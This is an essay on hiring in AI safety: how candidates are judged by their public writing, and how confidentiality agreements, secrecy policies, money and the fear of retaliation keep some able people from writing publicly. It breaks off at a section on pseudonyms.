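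References look much more important, but the raw figures exaggerate their effect. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 0.7% of applicants with no references, 6.6% of those with one and 11.5% of those with two. MATS collected references only at the second stage, so many applicants without them had already failed the first. More usefully, references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other kinds did, as the employers Teichman interviewed would have expected.

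Getting into a program is also different from doing well in it. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared the applications of three earlier groups of 55 to 67 fellows with mentors' later ratings of them. The application data, which included test scores, education and, for two of the groups, publication record, accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. These figures are probably too high because the groups were small and the analysis used several features. MATS recommended continuing to review publication records because they were the most consistent signal, but the detailed analysis found no feature that strongly predicted ratings in all three groups. Only applicants who had been selected received ratings, so publications may be more useful for choosing among all applicants than these results suggest.

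In three groups of applicants, a higher score on a standard coding test made admission considerably more likely, but the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of how well the fellows did. This is the clearest reason for caution about relying on what selectors say they value. Employers could be overvaluing public writing in the same way, or they could be undervaluing it. The comparison with mentors' ratings didn't include blogs or forum profiles, so it doesn't show which.

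## People whose work or position keeps them from writing publicly

An evaluator who looks only at public work will overlook able people who publish little. *Uncommon career advice*, a forum post by someone who had run an AI safety project, attributes most rejections to a "failure to demonstrate" the qualities a job requires. If one group of candidates finds it much harder to demonstrate those qualities than another, the evaluator will rate that group lower even if both are equally good.

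Suppose there are two groups of 100 candidates each, and each group includes 20 strong people. The first group are students who can publish what they like, and 60% of them do. The second group work under confidentiality agreements, and only 20% publish. If strong and weak candidates within each group are equally likely to publish, an evaluator who considers only published candidates will see 12 strong people from the first group and 4 from the second, and may wrongly conclude that the first group has three times as many strong people.

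Reading every post fairly doesn't solve this. In both groups, one in five published candidates is strong, so the evaluator could judge each of them correctly and still never hear of the 24 strong people who haven't published, 16 of whom are in the second group.

Treating silence as a bad sign can make the error worse. Suppose that strong students are more eager to publish, so that 18 of the 20 strong ones do, along with 42 of the other 80. Only 2 of the 40 silent students are strong, or 5%. In the second group, contracts keep both strong and weak people from publishing, so 16 of the 80 silent members are strong, or 20%. An evaluator who applied the student rate to them would put their chance of being strong at a quarter of its true value. Asking people why they haven't published would help, but a weak candidate can also say that their best work is secret.

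### What AI companies stop their staff from saying

A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to reveal what they learned at work, which can include their own results. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even using public information.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or even to acknowledge the promise. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars, according to Piper's report as quoted by Willison (2024). One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

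Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its exit papers (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI said it would drop the non-disparagement clause and release former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024).

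More than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements with OpenAI, according to the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The post warned that readers could easily and wrongly take these people's silence to mean they had no criticisms. It asked former staff who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. But one person released by OpenAI noticed that they still weren't allowed to mention the original agreement. They kept quiet until they had asked for and received permission, so even the silence of someone free to criticise OpenAI could be misleading.

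The clause may have suppressed less criticism than its wording suggests. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had signed it but said the threat of financial penalties never affected their decisions. They thought confidentiality agreements did more to discourage criticism, as did researchers' own wish to be neutral experts and the companies' informal power, for example to collaborate less or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.

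Confidentiality also matters more for a researcher's reputation, because it can cover the research itself. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, to stop competitors from benefiting. One anonymous source told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was "a career killer for a researcher", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. That is most plausible for someone junior, because a six-month delay could keep a new researcher's only paper out of this year's job applications, while someone with 30 papers would hardly notice.

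Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that DeepMind accounted for 49% of hires for research and advanced engineering jobs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. The firm that compiled the figures thought the lab's publishing rules might have made it less attractive. Current and former staff also blamed rivals' pay offers and sinking morale, so the fall doesn't measure how much researchers care about being able to publish.

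In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff about legal limits on what they could say. Some contracts banned criticism for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google said it didn't apply the ban to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers wanted the old ones changed too.

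These agreements probably harm people's careers less at famous companies than at obscure ones. "OpenAI" on a CV is a strong credential, and several of the former staff listed in the LessWrong post had moved to senior jobs in government or at safety organisations. Some, such as Paul Christiano, also had a long public record. An engineer at an obscure company has neither advantage and may be just as unable to show their work.

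### Research that seems too dangerous to publish

Some organisations keep research secret because they fear that publishing it could do harm. In 2018 the research nonprofit MIRI made most of its work "nondisclosed-by-default", so that results would stay inside the organisation unless it decided to release them. MIRI's reasons, given in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), were that an idea that helps people make AI safe might also help them build powerful AI sooner, and that it's hard to know in advance which ideas will do this.

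MIRI illustrated the difficulty with two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. A safety idea like that would be harmless to share. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Sharing a safety idea like that could speed up the technology MIRI was worried about. Its researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where they could mention ideas to colleagues without first considering how each one might be misused.

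MIRI expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. MIRI would have fewer chances to try working with outside researchers and see who was good, and donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support. To offset some of the recruitment problem, it invited possible recruits to talk to a staff member, apply for a summer programme or attend a four-and-a-half-day workshop. It did not require a PhD or earlier research, but the workshops were open only to people one staff member thought were probably good enough for a technical job there. Anyone who wanted to work on the most exciting projects had to be in Berkeley. A newcomer could therefore join without publishing anything, but only by impressing people in person.

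Two years later, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, said that the new research directions had "largely failed", as *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* records. In the meantime, outsiders had little way of telling a project close to a breakthrough from one getting nowhere. A researcher who left after those years might also have had little to show the next employer, however good their work was.

Secrecy did less harm to the standing of people who already had a public reputation. One LessWrong user defended MIRI's progress by citing a result that Soares had mentioned but not published. The user hadn't seen the proof but trusted Soares to be telling the truth. A newcomer claiming an equally good secret result would probably have convinced nobody.

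### Government, money and language

Officials have their own reasons to say little in public. In the discussion of OpenAI's agreements, one participant argued that people who lead work on AI policy or safety evaluations should usually avoid disparaging AI companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan. Someone who hopes to hold such a post may also worry that an opponent could later quote their old blog posts against them. Writing nothing is safest, but it leaves an official with no public work to show if they later want a job at an AI safety organisation.

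Officials without public work may also find it hard to overcome an employer's assumptions. One person with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people in AI safety had told them that former government staff were too rigid and rule-bound. This person replied that public health workers constantly tackle new problems without enough information or resources. Memos and plans might have supported this, but officials often can't share them.

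Other people are free to write but lack the time. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) described six months of trying to enter the field as a freelance web designer and developer. Marais redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website without pay, took courses, attended events and kept doing commercial work to pay the bills. By June, Marais had promising leads but no confirmed contract. Advisers had repeatedly told Marais to start writing publicly, which employers often recommend too. Marais thought this made sense for a communications job but might be a poor use of time for an operations specialist.

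Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared this doubt. West thought candidates should demonstrate success in the work they want to be hired for, which usually doesn't involve writing. But success in a general role can be hard to show directly. For example, West thought writing about recruitment might be one of the better ways to show skill as a recruiter, even though recruiters don't write much.

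Another career changer, Karen Maria Alston, asked whether the system was unintentionally selecting "people who can afford extended periods of uncertainty" rather than those who could contribute most. Alston's concern covered volunteering, networking and self-education as well as public writing, and Alston said that a mentor was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income. Marais wondered whether some of this selection was appropriate, since jobs in a field with few donors remain uncertain even for people who get them. That may justify looking for people who can live with risk, but savings or a partner's salary can make someone look more tolerant of risk than an equally determined person who has to pay the rent alone.

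The 2026 interviews with experienced professionals support Alston's concern about money. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Another three said they could afford the move but knew people who couldn't. Seven no longer felt able to keep investing in it. Three had received career-change grants or paid fellowships. However, one person who made the move successfully said that outsiders found the grants hard to understand and navigate.

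A shortage of jobs could explain much of this without any bias towards public writers. One of Marais's readers pointed out that if demand for generalists were huge, they wouldn't have to do months of unpaid work first. Another had more than 20 years' experience in communications and had already worked for AI safety organisations, but hadn't found the staff shortage others described. If a professional communicator also struggles, a lack of public writing can't be the only barrier. People who have had a hard time are also more likely to join such a discussion or agree to an interview, so these cases can't show how often capable people give up.

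Public writing also takes longer for people who aren't fluent in English. LessWrong recommends literal machine translation, which lets them write in their own language but may make a clear thinker sound clumsy. They still have to answer readers' objections in the comments.

### What is lost when work stays private

Evaluators have good reasons to want public work despite these biases. Other people can find mistakes in it and build on it, so a published result can be worth more to the field than an equally good private one. A funder who knows that two researchers are equally able might still reasonably support the one who publishes.

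Someone who reviewed AI safety organisations for donors in 2018 struggled with MIRI's new policy of withholding research. They did not want donors to push researchers into revealing dangerous ideas. But a group that had failed to produce anything, or that just enjoyed feeling it had exciting secrets, could also cite danger as its reason for publishing nothing. The reviewer also worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to possible recruits.

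Donors were still asking about this in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. One reader asked for a list of MIRI's recent projects and their costs, with at least the number of hours spent on anything too dangerous to describe. An employee replied that people overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for safety reasons. The employee said MIRI wanted to stay free to try unusual projects without exhaustively justifying each one, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less money. The employee acknowledged that a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing but still considered it the right bet, and outsiders who couldn't examine the work had to take their word for both claims.

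Ignoring public writing could also hurt people without contacts, because evaluators might rely more on personal acquaintance, as they did for some LTFF grants. A researcher with confidential work and influential friends might benefit, but a student who knows nobody in the field would lose one of the few ways to get noticed.

### Other ways to show ability

References are already common in AI safety hiring, and they suit people who can't publish because a colleague can vouch for their judgement without revealing the work. But they favour people with the right colleagues. West had considered asking trusted contacts to refer highly skilled generalists, and expected them to apply that standard well, but saw that this would mean not hiring from outside West's own circle. References from other fields could widen the circle, but employers would have to learn how to interpret them, and three organisations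 in the 2026 interviews had difficulty with credentials from outside AI safety.

Work tests need neither contacts nor a public record. They also suit people bound by confidentiality, because the candidate produces something new. In the invented example, 120 of the 200 candidates haven't published. Giving them all a four-hour test would take 480 hours of their time and could reveal up to 24 strong people, or one for every 20 hours. That compares well with asking every candidate to spend 40 hours on a blog post. But somebody has to mark 120 tests, and if there is only one job, almost everyone will have taken the test without being hired.

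Many organisations have tried work tests, some of them very demanding. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two tests that took eight hours in total. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted. In-person tests that take several days are difficult for people who need a visa or can't leave their current job. A short, paid test that candidates can do at home would avoid most of these problems, as long as it measured the skills the job needed. One organisation reportedly tested for different skills from those in its job description.

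Private work samples take less effort to prepare because the work already exists. An operations manager could show an employer a budget or hiring plan with the sensitive details removed. This won't help someone whose contract forbids showing the work outside the company.

Mark Aiken, another reader of Marais's post, suggested short contracts instead. An organisation could hire someone briefly to write a communications strategy or improve its recruitment process. Even without a permanent job offer, the worker would have earned some money and have something to discuss with the next employer. Marais was exploring a service to connect freelancers with AI safety organisations, but first wanted to find out what stopped those organisations from using freelancers. Contracts would also have to fit around existing jobs. One software engineer already volunteering for a group that works on AI and animals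 found it hard to contribute much while working full time.

Confidential review could help people whose work is too sensitive even for a prospective employer to see. The 2018 reviewer suggested that a few large donors could read MIRI's secret research and vouch for it to smaller donors, but didn't know whether MIRI was already doing this. The same approach might work for job candidates. A trusted researcher could promise secrecy, read a candidate's work and tell the employer only whether it was good. If an AI company owns the work, it would have to agree to the review, and it has little reason to help a valued employee leave. MIRI's case is easier because it kept its research secret to stop dangerous ideas from spreading rather than to protect a product.

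Better contracts and laws would let more people speak for themselves. The changes at OpenAI and Google restored some freedom to criticise, but ordinary confidentiality rules can still cover research. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these rules kept them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report something illegal, and the risks the staff feared weren't illegal yet. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging the US Congress to strengthen proposed protections for AI whistleblowers. Such a law could protect someone who reports a danger, but researchers still couldn't describe confidential experiments in job applications.

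A researcher can sometimes negotiate an exception to a secrecy policy before taking a job. One person who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI discussed the policy with their new employer and announced that their own research would remain public by default. They already had published work and could explain what they would lose by stopping. Newcomers, who most need a public record, are in a much weaker position to ask for the same terms.

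## Throwaway accounts and what they reveal about fear of retaliation

Some people who have the time and freedom to write publicly still hide their names when they criticise a funder, an employer or a well-known researcher. By early 2023, a few months after FTX collapsed, this was so common on the EA Forum that users were arguing about it. One user spent about five minutes skimming a few days of posts and comments and listed ten new anonymous accounts, with names such as "whistleblower9" and "temp_". Many people using such accounts said they feared losing grants or jobs. If that fear is justified, a newcomer who wants to build a reputation by writing has to avoid some subjects, and the opinions people publish under their own names are a biased sample of what they think.

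### Two critics who signed

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the field's original and most influential, and argued that it mixed contested moral values into the analysis of risk.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were early-career researchers when they criticised the leading figures in their own field in *Democratising Risk*. In the forum post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that they had lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They published the 28th version after more than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Cremer reported that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely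 for fear of offending funders. These scholars said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether this was true. They considered publishing anonymously, but signed the paper because they wanted a community in which nobody had to be afraid to do so. Some readers then told them privately that they agreed, but asked not to be named.

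Funders replied within days. Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, offered to help find money for people who wanted to write in-depth critiques of the movement's ideas. Another grantmaker said they would not hold the paper against its authors or their institutions in their own funding decisions. Someone replying on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for the organization. The head of EA Funds was also interested in funding critiques.

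The pressure described in Cremer's post came from colleagues who were guessing how funders would react, and they may have guessed wrong. Cremer doesn't accuse any funder of punishing the authors. A young researcher can still lose a mentor who misjudges Open Philanthropy, so fear of retaliation can do real damage to a critic's career even if no funder retaliates.

Some readers blamed the paper for its reception. One thought it tried to cover too much and often asserted things without arguing for them. This reader agreed that a field is in a terrible state if criticism ruins careers, but thought funders were right to withhold money from people who consistently argue badly. Another doubted that funders could judge the quality of research separately from how far it agreed with their own conclusions. This ambiguity makes cases of retaliation hard to count, because somebody can usually find a weakness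 in a rejected critic's proposal.

Cremer later wrote on the EA Forum that effective altruists had so far been kind to her, and that she hoped her example would show others that signing was "not so bad". But people had told her the paper would damage an institution, and had insinuated that she was using pseudonyms to promote her work in other people's comment sections. She had also met MacAskill to propose reforms. By her account, he said he was busy and would pass them to his team, and she never heard back. Being ignored is much milder than losing a grant, but it may still discourage other critics.

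The authors had also worried about how other people's names would affect readers. They worked on an early draft with Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movement, but ended the collaboration partly because they wanted a different tone and content, and partly because they expected many effective altruists to dismiss anything with Torres's name on it. They also decided not to promote the paper by advertising the respected people who had helped with it. Signing a critique exposes its author to retaliation and can also lead readers to judge the argument by who wrote it.

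### Anonymous complaints about funders

In January 2023 a group calling itself ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a long post that called effective altruism's decision-making centralised, opaque and unaccountable. The group explained its anonymity in an extract, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*. The extract distinguished "shallow" critiques, such as an argument for rating a charity programme 12% higher, from "deep" ones, which attack the movement's basic methods or prominent figures. The group thought effective altruists welcomed shallow critiques and resisted deep ones.

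Its best example came from a contest for criticism of the movement. A pseudonymous entry warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and won nothing. A related comment gave several reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, but its author deleted it after heavy downvoting. Both looked much better after FTX collapsed. The episode shows that readers undervalued an important warning, but not that anyone would have punished the entry's author, since nobody knew who the author was.

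ConcernedEAs believed funders who said they welcomed disagreement, but still wouldn't rely on them. The grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions and knew one another, so an applicant who admitted unorthodox views to one might lose access to the others too. The group also cited Cremer and Kemp's experience. It wrote on the EA Forum that it would probably stay anonymous until funders sent "costly signals" that deep criticism was safe. It thought the most important step was to bring people with very different opinions into grantmaking and hiring decisions.

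One critic of ConcernedEAs replied, with about 25% confidence, that wanting to be anonymous was a sign of not belonging in the movement. Someone else asked whether the group could reasonably take that remark as evidence that signing their names would hurt their chances of getting a job. The critic conceded that their disagreements might make them unsuitable for some projects, though probably not for most, and thought it would be more efficient for employers to know. An employer could sincerely see such a rejection as a judgement of fit, while the candidate saw it as punishment.

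Three weeks later, someone using a throwaway account published *Why People Use Burner Accounts* (2023). The writer worked for an organisation that received significant funding from Open Philanthropy, and alleged that some groups, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, kept blacklists of people they wouldn't invite or support. The writer said organisers justified these exclusions by calling people "epistemically weak" or not "truth-seeking" enough, and also alleged that an inner circle of grantees could simply ask for money, often after they had spent it.

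The writer's main example of late funding turned out to be wrong. The post claimed that Open Philanthropy had bailed out Future Forum, a conference held on 4–7 August 2022, after it had to change venues and went into debt. Future Forum's lead organiser gave the dates of the three emails approving its grants, the last of which was sent on 18 July, and said that the budget had included money for emergencies and the event had never been in debt. The head of a company that helped run it confirmed this, and the writer retracted the claim. Even a late grant would not have proved favouritism. Someone from the LTFF added that projects with unexpected costs should apply for money afterwards, because topping up a few of them is cheaper than overfunding them all.

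The allegation about blacklists remained unproved. When a commenter asked how a blacklist differs from an organisation's ordinary hiring decisions, the writer said that a blacklist rests on a weak reason or none, and admitted never having seen one. Another commenter hadn't seen good evidence of blacklists either, but agreed that phrases like "weak epistemics" often mean nothing and work as a show of power. That commenter wanted people to state the actual fault, such as often making false claims, which a rejected person could at least answer.

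### Omega's reviews of two research organisations

Omega's authors were anonymous but took much more care over evidence. The two main authors were an AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. In spring 2023 they began a series on AI safety organisations that had received more than $10 million with little outside evaluation. Omega said the first post, on Redwood Research, took at least 50 hours to write. They argued that Redwood had produced too little for the roughly $21 million it had received, had too few experienced machine-learning researchers, and had a work culture that burned people out.

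Omega had shown Redwood a draft and made corrections. Redwood's leaders privately disputed the claim that they didn't treat culture and diversity as priorities. Jacob Steinhardt, an academic who advised Redwood, objected publicly that Omega's way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad in its early years. He rated Redwood's chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, on a par with research scientists at a top university, which led some contributors to the critique to raise their opinion of Shlegeris. Readers can correct an anonymous author much as they would a named one, as long as the author keeps using the account and replies.

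Omega's second review, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (June 2023), called the research of Conjecture, a London startup, low-quality and advised most people to work elsewhere. It also alleged that Conjecture and its chief executive had misrepresented the company to funders and government. Omega gave almost no details of these incidents because its sources had asked for confidentiality, and acknowledged that this made it hard for Conjecture to respond.

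Conjecture called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It agreed that its research output had been weak, which it had already said publicly. It believed that most of the material came from confidential discussions with a group of about 15 grant advisers in August 2022, and that either someone had leaked them or one of the authors had taken part. It also suspected that disagreements over strategy were turning into attacks on its reputation. Omega replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and its authors' own impressions, and that the allegations of misrepresentation didn't come from those discussions. Omega softened the tone and removed two details, but refused to rewrite the post as a list of questions.

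One reader pointed out that they couldn't judge whether Conjecture had harmed relations with British policymakers, because the writers, their informants and the policymakers were all anonymous. *Against anonymous hit pieces* accepted anonymity for whistleblowing, but considered it open to abuse when unnamed people attack someone's character or urge others to stop hiring and funding. It asked Omega to disclose its funding and conflicts of interest. The request was reasonable, since a reader would want to know if an author worked for a competitor, but in a small field a full answer could reveal who the authors were.

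Conjecture handled money and administration in London for two training programmes, MATS and ARENA. Omega suggested that people who wanted a place on either one might be reluctant to criticise the company, and recommended that both programmes find a neutral sponsor.

The authors hid their names, but publishing was still uncomfortable. One of them, posting on the forum as Omega, wrote that the days after publication had been tough and that some comments made them feel suspected of deceiving people. Oliver Habryka, who disagreed strongly with both reviews but wanted more people to examine organisations in the field, offered to help, and Omega accepted in *Omega's Shortform*. Omega had promised to review Anthropic next, and a reader later regretted that the series had not continued.

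### When the target has lawyers

Forum users mostly worry about a grantmaker's private opinion, but organisations that openly criticise an AI company can be subpoenaed. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* describes how OpenAI responded to opponents of its restructuring in 2025. The company sent broad subpoenas to Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, and six other nonprofits that had criticised it. It asked for their communications about Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It also asked Encode about its support for SB 53, California's AI safety law.

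OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that opposition from several nonprofits had raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, which gave OpenAI a reason to request some information from it. The request about SB 53 is harder to explain by the lawsuit. Even a subpoena with a legitimate purpose takes up a small nonprofit's time and leaves it with legal fees, which may deter others from criticizing publicly.

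An AI safety leader also told TechCrunch that OpenAI's government affairs team and its research organisation were growing apart. A researcher there could sincerely welcome criticism while a colleague in another department responds to it with a subpoena. Any grantmaker's promise not to hold criticism against applicants has a similar limit on a smaller scale, because it covers only that grantmaker's own decisions.

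### Why people might hide without anyone being punished

Quinn (2023), in *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, took throwaway accounts as a sign that something in the community needed fixing, even if their users were responding sensibly to it. Shlegeris was less convinced, arguing that people's wish to hide is not strong evidence that they need to. Another commenter made the point in terms of probability, saying that throwaway accounts are weak evidence of retaliation if they would be nearly as common without it. How common they would be without it depends on people's other reasons for using them.

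People could fear retaliation even if it rarely happens. One participant suspected a cascade in which a few claims about retaliation lead some critics to post anonymously, others take the anonymity as proof of danger, and more critics then hide their names. This resembles the herding in the voting experiments, except that people are copying one another's caution. The participant would have been very surprised to learn that retaliation was widespread, partly because so many anonymous posts were mild. Another participant thought critics overestimated how much anyone remembered, since the strongest reaction their own posts had ever drawn at conferences was a cheerful remark about one on snakebites.

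Other people posted anonymously for reasons other than fear of AI safety funders. One user happily voiced controversial opinions at a local effective altruism group, but posted anonymously because a journalist might quote them or an outside employer might find the post through a search engine. Several had jobs outside the movement in which reputation mattered. One didn't want their friends to suffer for their opinions. Another said they usually used a throwaway account just because an argument might get annoying. If every AI safety funder promised to be tolerant, it wouldn't make any of these people more willing to sign their names.

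The reasons people give for posting anonymously may also be misleading. One commenter expected people to say they feared retaliation whether they were worried about their careers or just a few odd looks, because readers sympathise with the first worry but may see the second as cowardly. The commenter thought effective altruist institutions punished disloyalty about as much as other white-collar employers. But in the cases the commenter knew of, people had got into trouble for supporting a disfavoured institution or losing an ordinary power struggle, not for writing forum posts.

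Posting anonymously can be sensible even when the risk of retaliation is small, because signing often brings little benefit. The throwaway author who alleged blacklists thought that even a 1–20% chance that Open Philanthropy had one was enough reason not to question a grant openly. Suppose that losing a funder's support would cost someone two years' income. A 1% risk then has an expected cost of about a week's income, and a 20% risk almost five months'. Someone who expects signing to be worth less than a week's income is better off staying anonymous in either case. We would therefore expect a forum full of throwaway accounts whether retaliation were common or happened to only one critic in a hundred.

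Some participants thought this calculation left out large benefits. A user named Ivy argued that the movement gives people status for criticising it bravely, and even for admitting afterwards that they were wrong. Someone who had publicly warned about FTX and been ignored would have been famous by the end of 2022. Another user replied that Ivy had missed the case in which powerful people take offence and ruin the critic's prospects. Ivy said she would rather find out whether the movement was like that. A person with savings and other job offers can take that risk more easily than someone whose visa depends on the next grant.

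### Claims of retaliation and claims of tolerance

The debate included at least one direct allegation of retaliation. An anonymous user said that an influential effective altruist had explicitly refused to support their project because of their opinions. The user inferred that the problem was their public criticism of senior people and organisations, because nobody had ever objected to their other views. They said they would have signed their name and given more details if senior staff had seemed eager to investigate such cases instead of assuring one another that they didn't happen. Another participant had heard of a candidate who lost a job opportunity because the employer knew from the candidate's public writing that the candidate didn't put enough weight on the far future, but the only source for that story was the candidate.

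People also had reason to think that organisations might record their opinions. The Centre for Effective Altruism had considered, but later scrapped, a system for scoring people who attended its conferences. According to an article quoted in the debate, it gave low scores to people who worked on global poverty or climate change, and the highest to those who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations. Some commenters doubted that this amounted to penalising dissent, but someone who had read about it could reasonably wonder whether others were scoring people too.

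However, one critic who listed about ten organisations they had criticised, including the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, thought they had benefited overall from criticising them. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, liked another person's criticism so much that it paid them tens of thousands of dollars and started a contest to get more. Someone replied that GiveWell had rewarded a technical criticism of its methods, whereas people get into trouble for pointing out conflicts of interest and abuses of power. ConcernedEAs drew a similar distinction between shallow and deep critiques. If this distinction is right, prizes for technical criticism are little evidence that it is safe to point out conflicts of interest or abuses of power.

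One employer described a hiring process that leaves little room for retaliation. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, told the forum that it ignored applicants' posting history and relied mainly on test tasks. It added that several of the forum's highest-karma users worked there. A good post could prompt an invitation to apply or serve as a writing sample if the organisation asked for one, but a heavily downvoted comment wouldn't count against anyone. Test tasks protect critics and help people who can't publish, because assessors can mark the work without considering what the candidate has said elsewhere. A fund choosing whom to pay for a year of independent research relies much more on general trust, so critics have more to fear from it.

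### Why both sides have so little evidence

Five throwaway accounts that report retaliation may belong to five people or to one, which makes it hard to judge how much evidence they provide. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that funders often punish critics, and considers each independent complaint twice as likely if they do. Five complaints from five people should raise that belief to 89%, but five from one person should raise it only to 33%. The forum forbids people to use several accounts to make an opinion look more popular, but readers can't check whether anyone has broken this rule. A troll has previously used several false identities, invented experts and falsely claimed to have attended events, all to discredit AI safety.

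Readers discount what anonymous critics report, and the critics may take this as further proof that nobody wants to listen. One participant suggested a partial remedy in which a trusted third party would learn who was behind an account, promise secrecy, and confirm only a few facts, such as where the person had worked. Another participant offered to do this for anyone who asked. The third party could also confirm that five complaints came from five people. But critics would have to trust someone who probably knows the people they are complaining about.

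The shortage of known cases is not very reassuring either. If people are afraid enough to keep quiet, nobody has to punish them, and the critiques they decide not to write leave no record. One well-known case can discourage hundreds of people. Cremer and Kemp's account may have had this effect on some readers, even though Cremer wanted to encourage them. ConcernedEAs used it to explain why they hid their identities, and *How democratic is effective altruism really*, a later critique by someone once closely involved in the movement, also cited Cremer when discussing conformity.

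The people who do sign are also likely to be those with the least to fear. One AI safety worker who had never suffered for speaking out, but knew others who had, listed possible reasons for the difference, including sharing the ethical views of most senior people, knowing how to phrase things for the audience, having achievements that nobody could ignore, and being a technical white man who wasn't on the political left. The list is only a guess, and a commenter who described himself as a white male leftist with controversial opinions replied that he had not suffered either.

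Suppose 100 people have a serious criticism of a funder. Twenty are well established and have a 2% risk of losing money if they sign it, and 80 are newcomers with a 20% risk. If only the established people sign, we would expect fewer than one of them to be punished. Everyone could then honestly report that criticism seems safe, even though the average risk across all 100 is about 16%.

None of this shows that retaliation is common. An argument that treats both many complaints and few complaints as signs of danger can't be tested, and it would apply equally to a funder who never punished anyone. One participant thought everyone in the debate had only "anecdotes and vibes".

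### What evidence could tell the explanations apart

One participant, Robi, offered to run an experiment. Robi would write a real grant proposal, ask grantmakers how much they would give, publish a harsh attack on them, and then apply. Another user replied that grantmakers might recognise the attack as part of the experiment Robi had just announced, and that their early estimates might not predict the final decision well. Robi joked about needing a throwaway account, then suggested finding someone the grantmakers wouldn't connect with the experiment.

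A single application wouldn't show much, however well Robi disguised it. The LTFF funded roughly 30% of applications in 2022–23. If criticising the fund lowered an applicant's chance from 30% to 20%, a study would need about 290 critics and 290 similar applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many people who have both signed a serious critique and applied for a grant.

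Funders could look for retaliation in their existing files by comparing the same people's applications before and after they published a critique. Outside reviewers could score the proposals without seeing the names. If critics' scores stayed the same while their success rate fell, retaliation would be a good explanation, especially if the fall was largest at the organisation they had criticised. If their scores fell too, worse proposals might explain the drop. This comparison would miss people who never applied because they expected a rejection.

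A survey could reach some of the people who post from throwaway accounts if it included those who had left the movement. It should ask which outcome respondents feared, from whom, and how likely they thought it was. If they expected retaliation far more often than it appeared to happen in funders' files, much of the fear would be mistaken. The survey could also ask whether they would sign the same criticism on a site that grantmakers could read but journalists and search engines could not. People who said yes would mostly be hiding their names from outsiders.

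Respondents might still claim the most sympathetic motive, so the survey would need to conceal each person's answer. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have kept quiet about a funder because I feared losing money". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30% of respondents have kept quiet for that reason. If fear of losing money were much more common in signed answers or forum posts than in the list experiment, some people would probably be using it to hide a less flattering motive.

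The forum's administrators could use email addresses and other account data to estimate how many people are behind the complaints, and publish the estimate without naming anybody. But the estimate might be wrong if a critic used a different address for each account, and critics who fear being identified might stop posting if they learned that the administrators had looked.

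## Long-lived pseudonyms and how easily authors can now be identified

A long-lived pseudonym, unlike a throwaway account, lets a critic build a track record without using their legal name. This works only while nobody connects the two names, and in 2026 language models made connecting them much easier.

### Scott Alexander's two names

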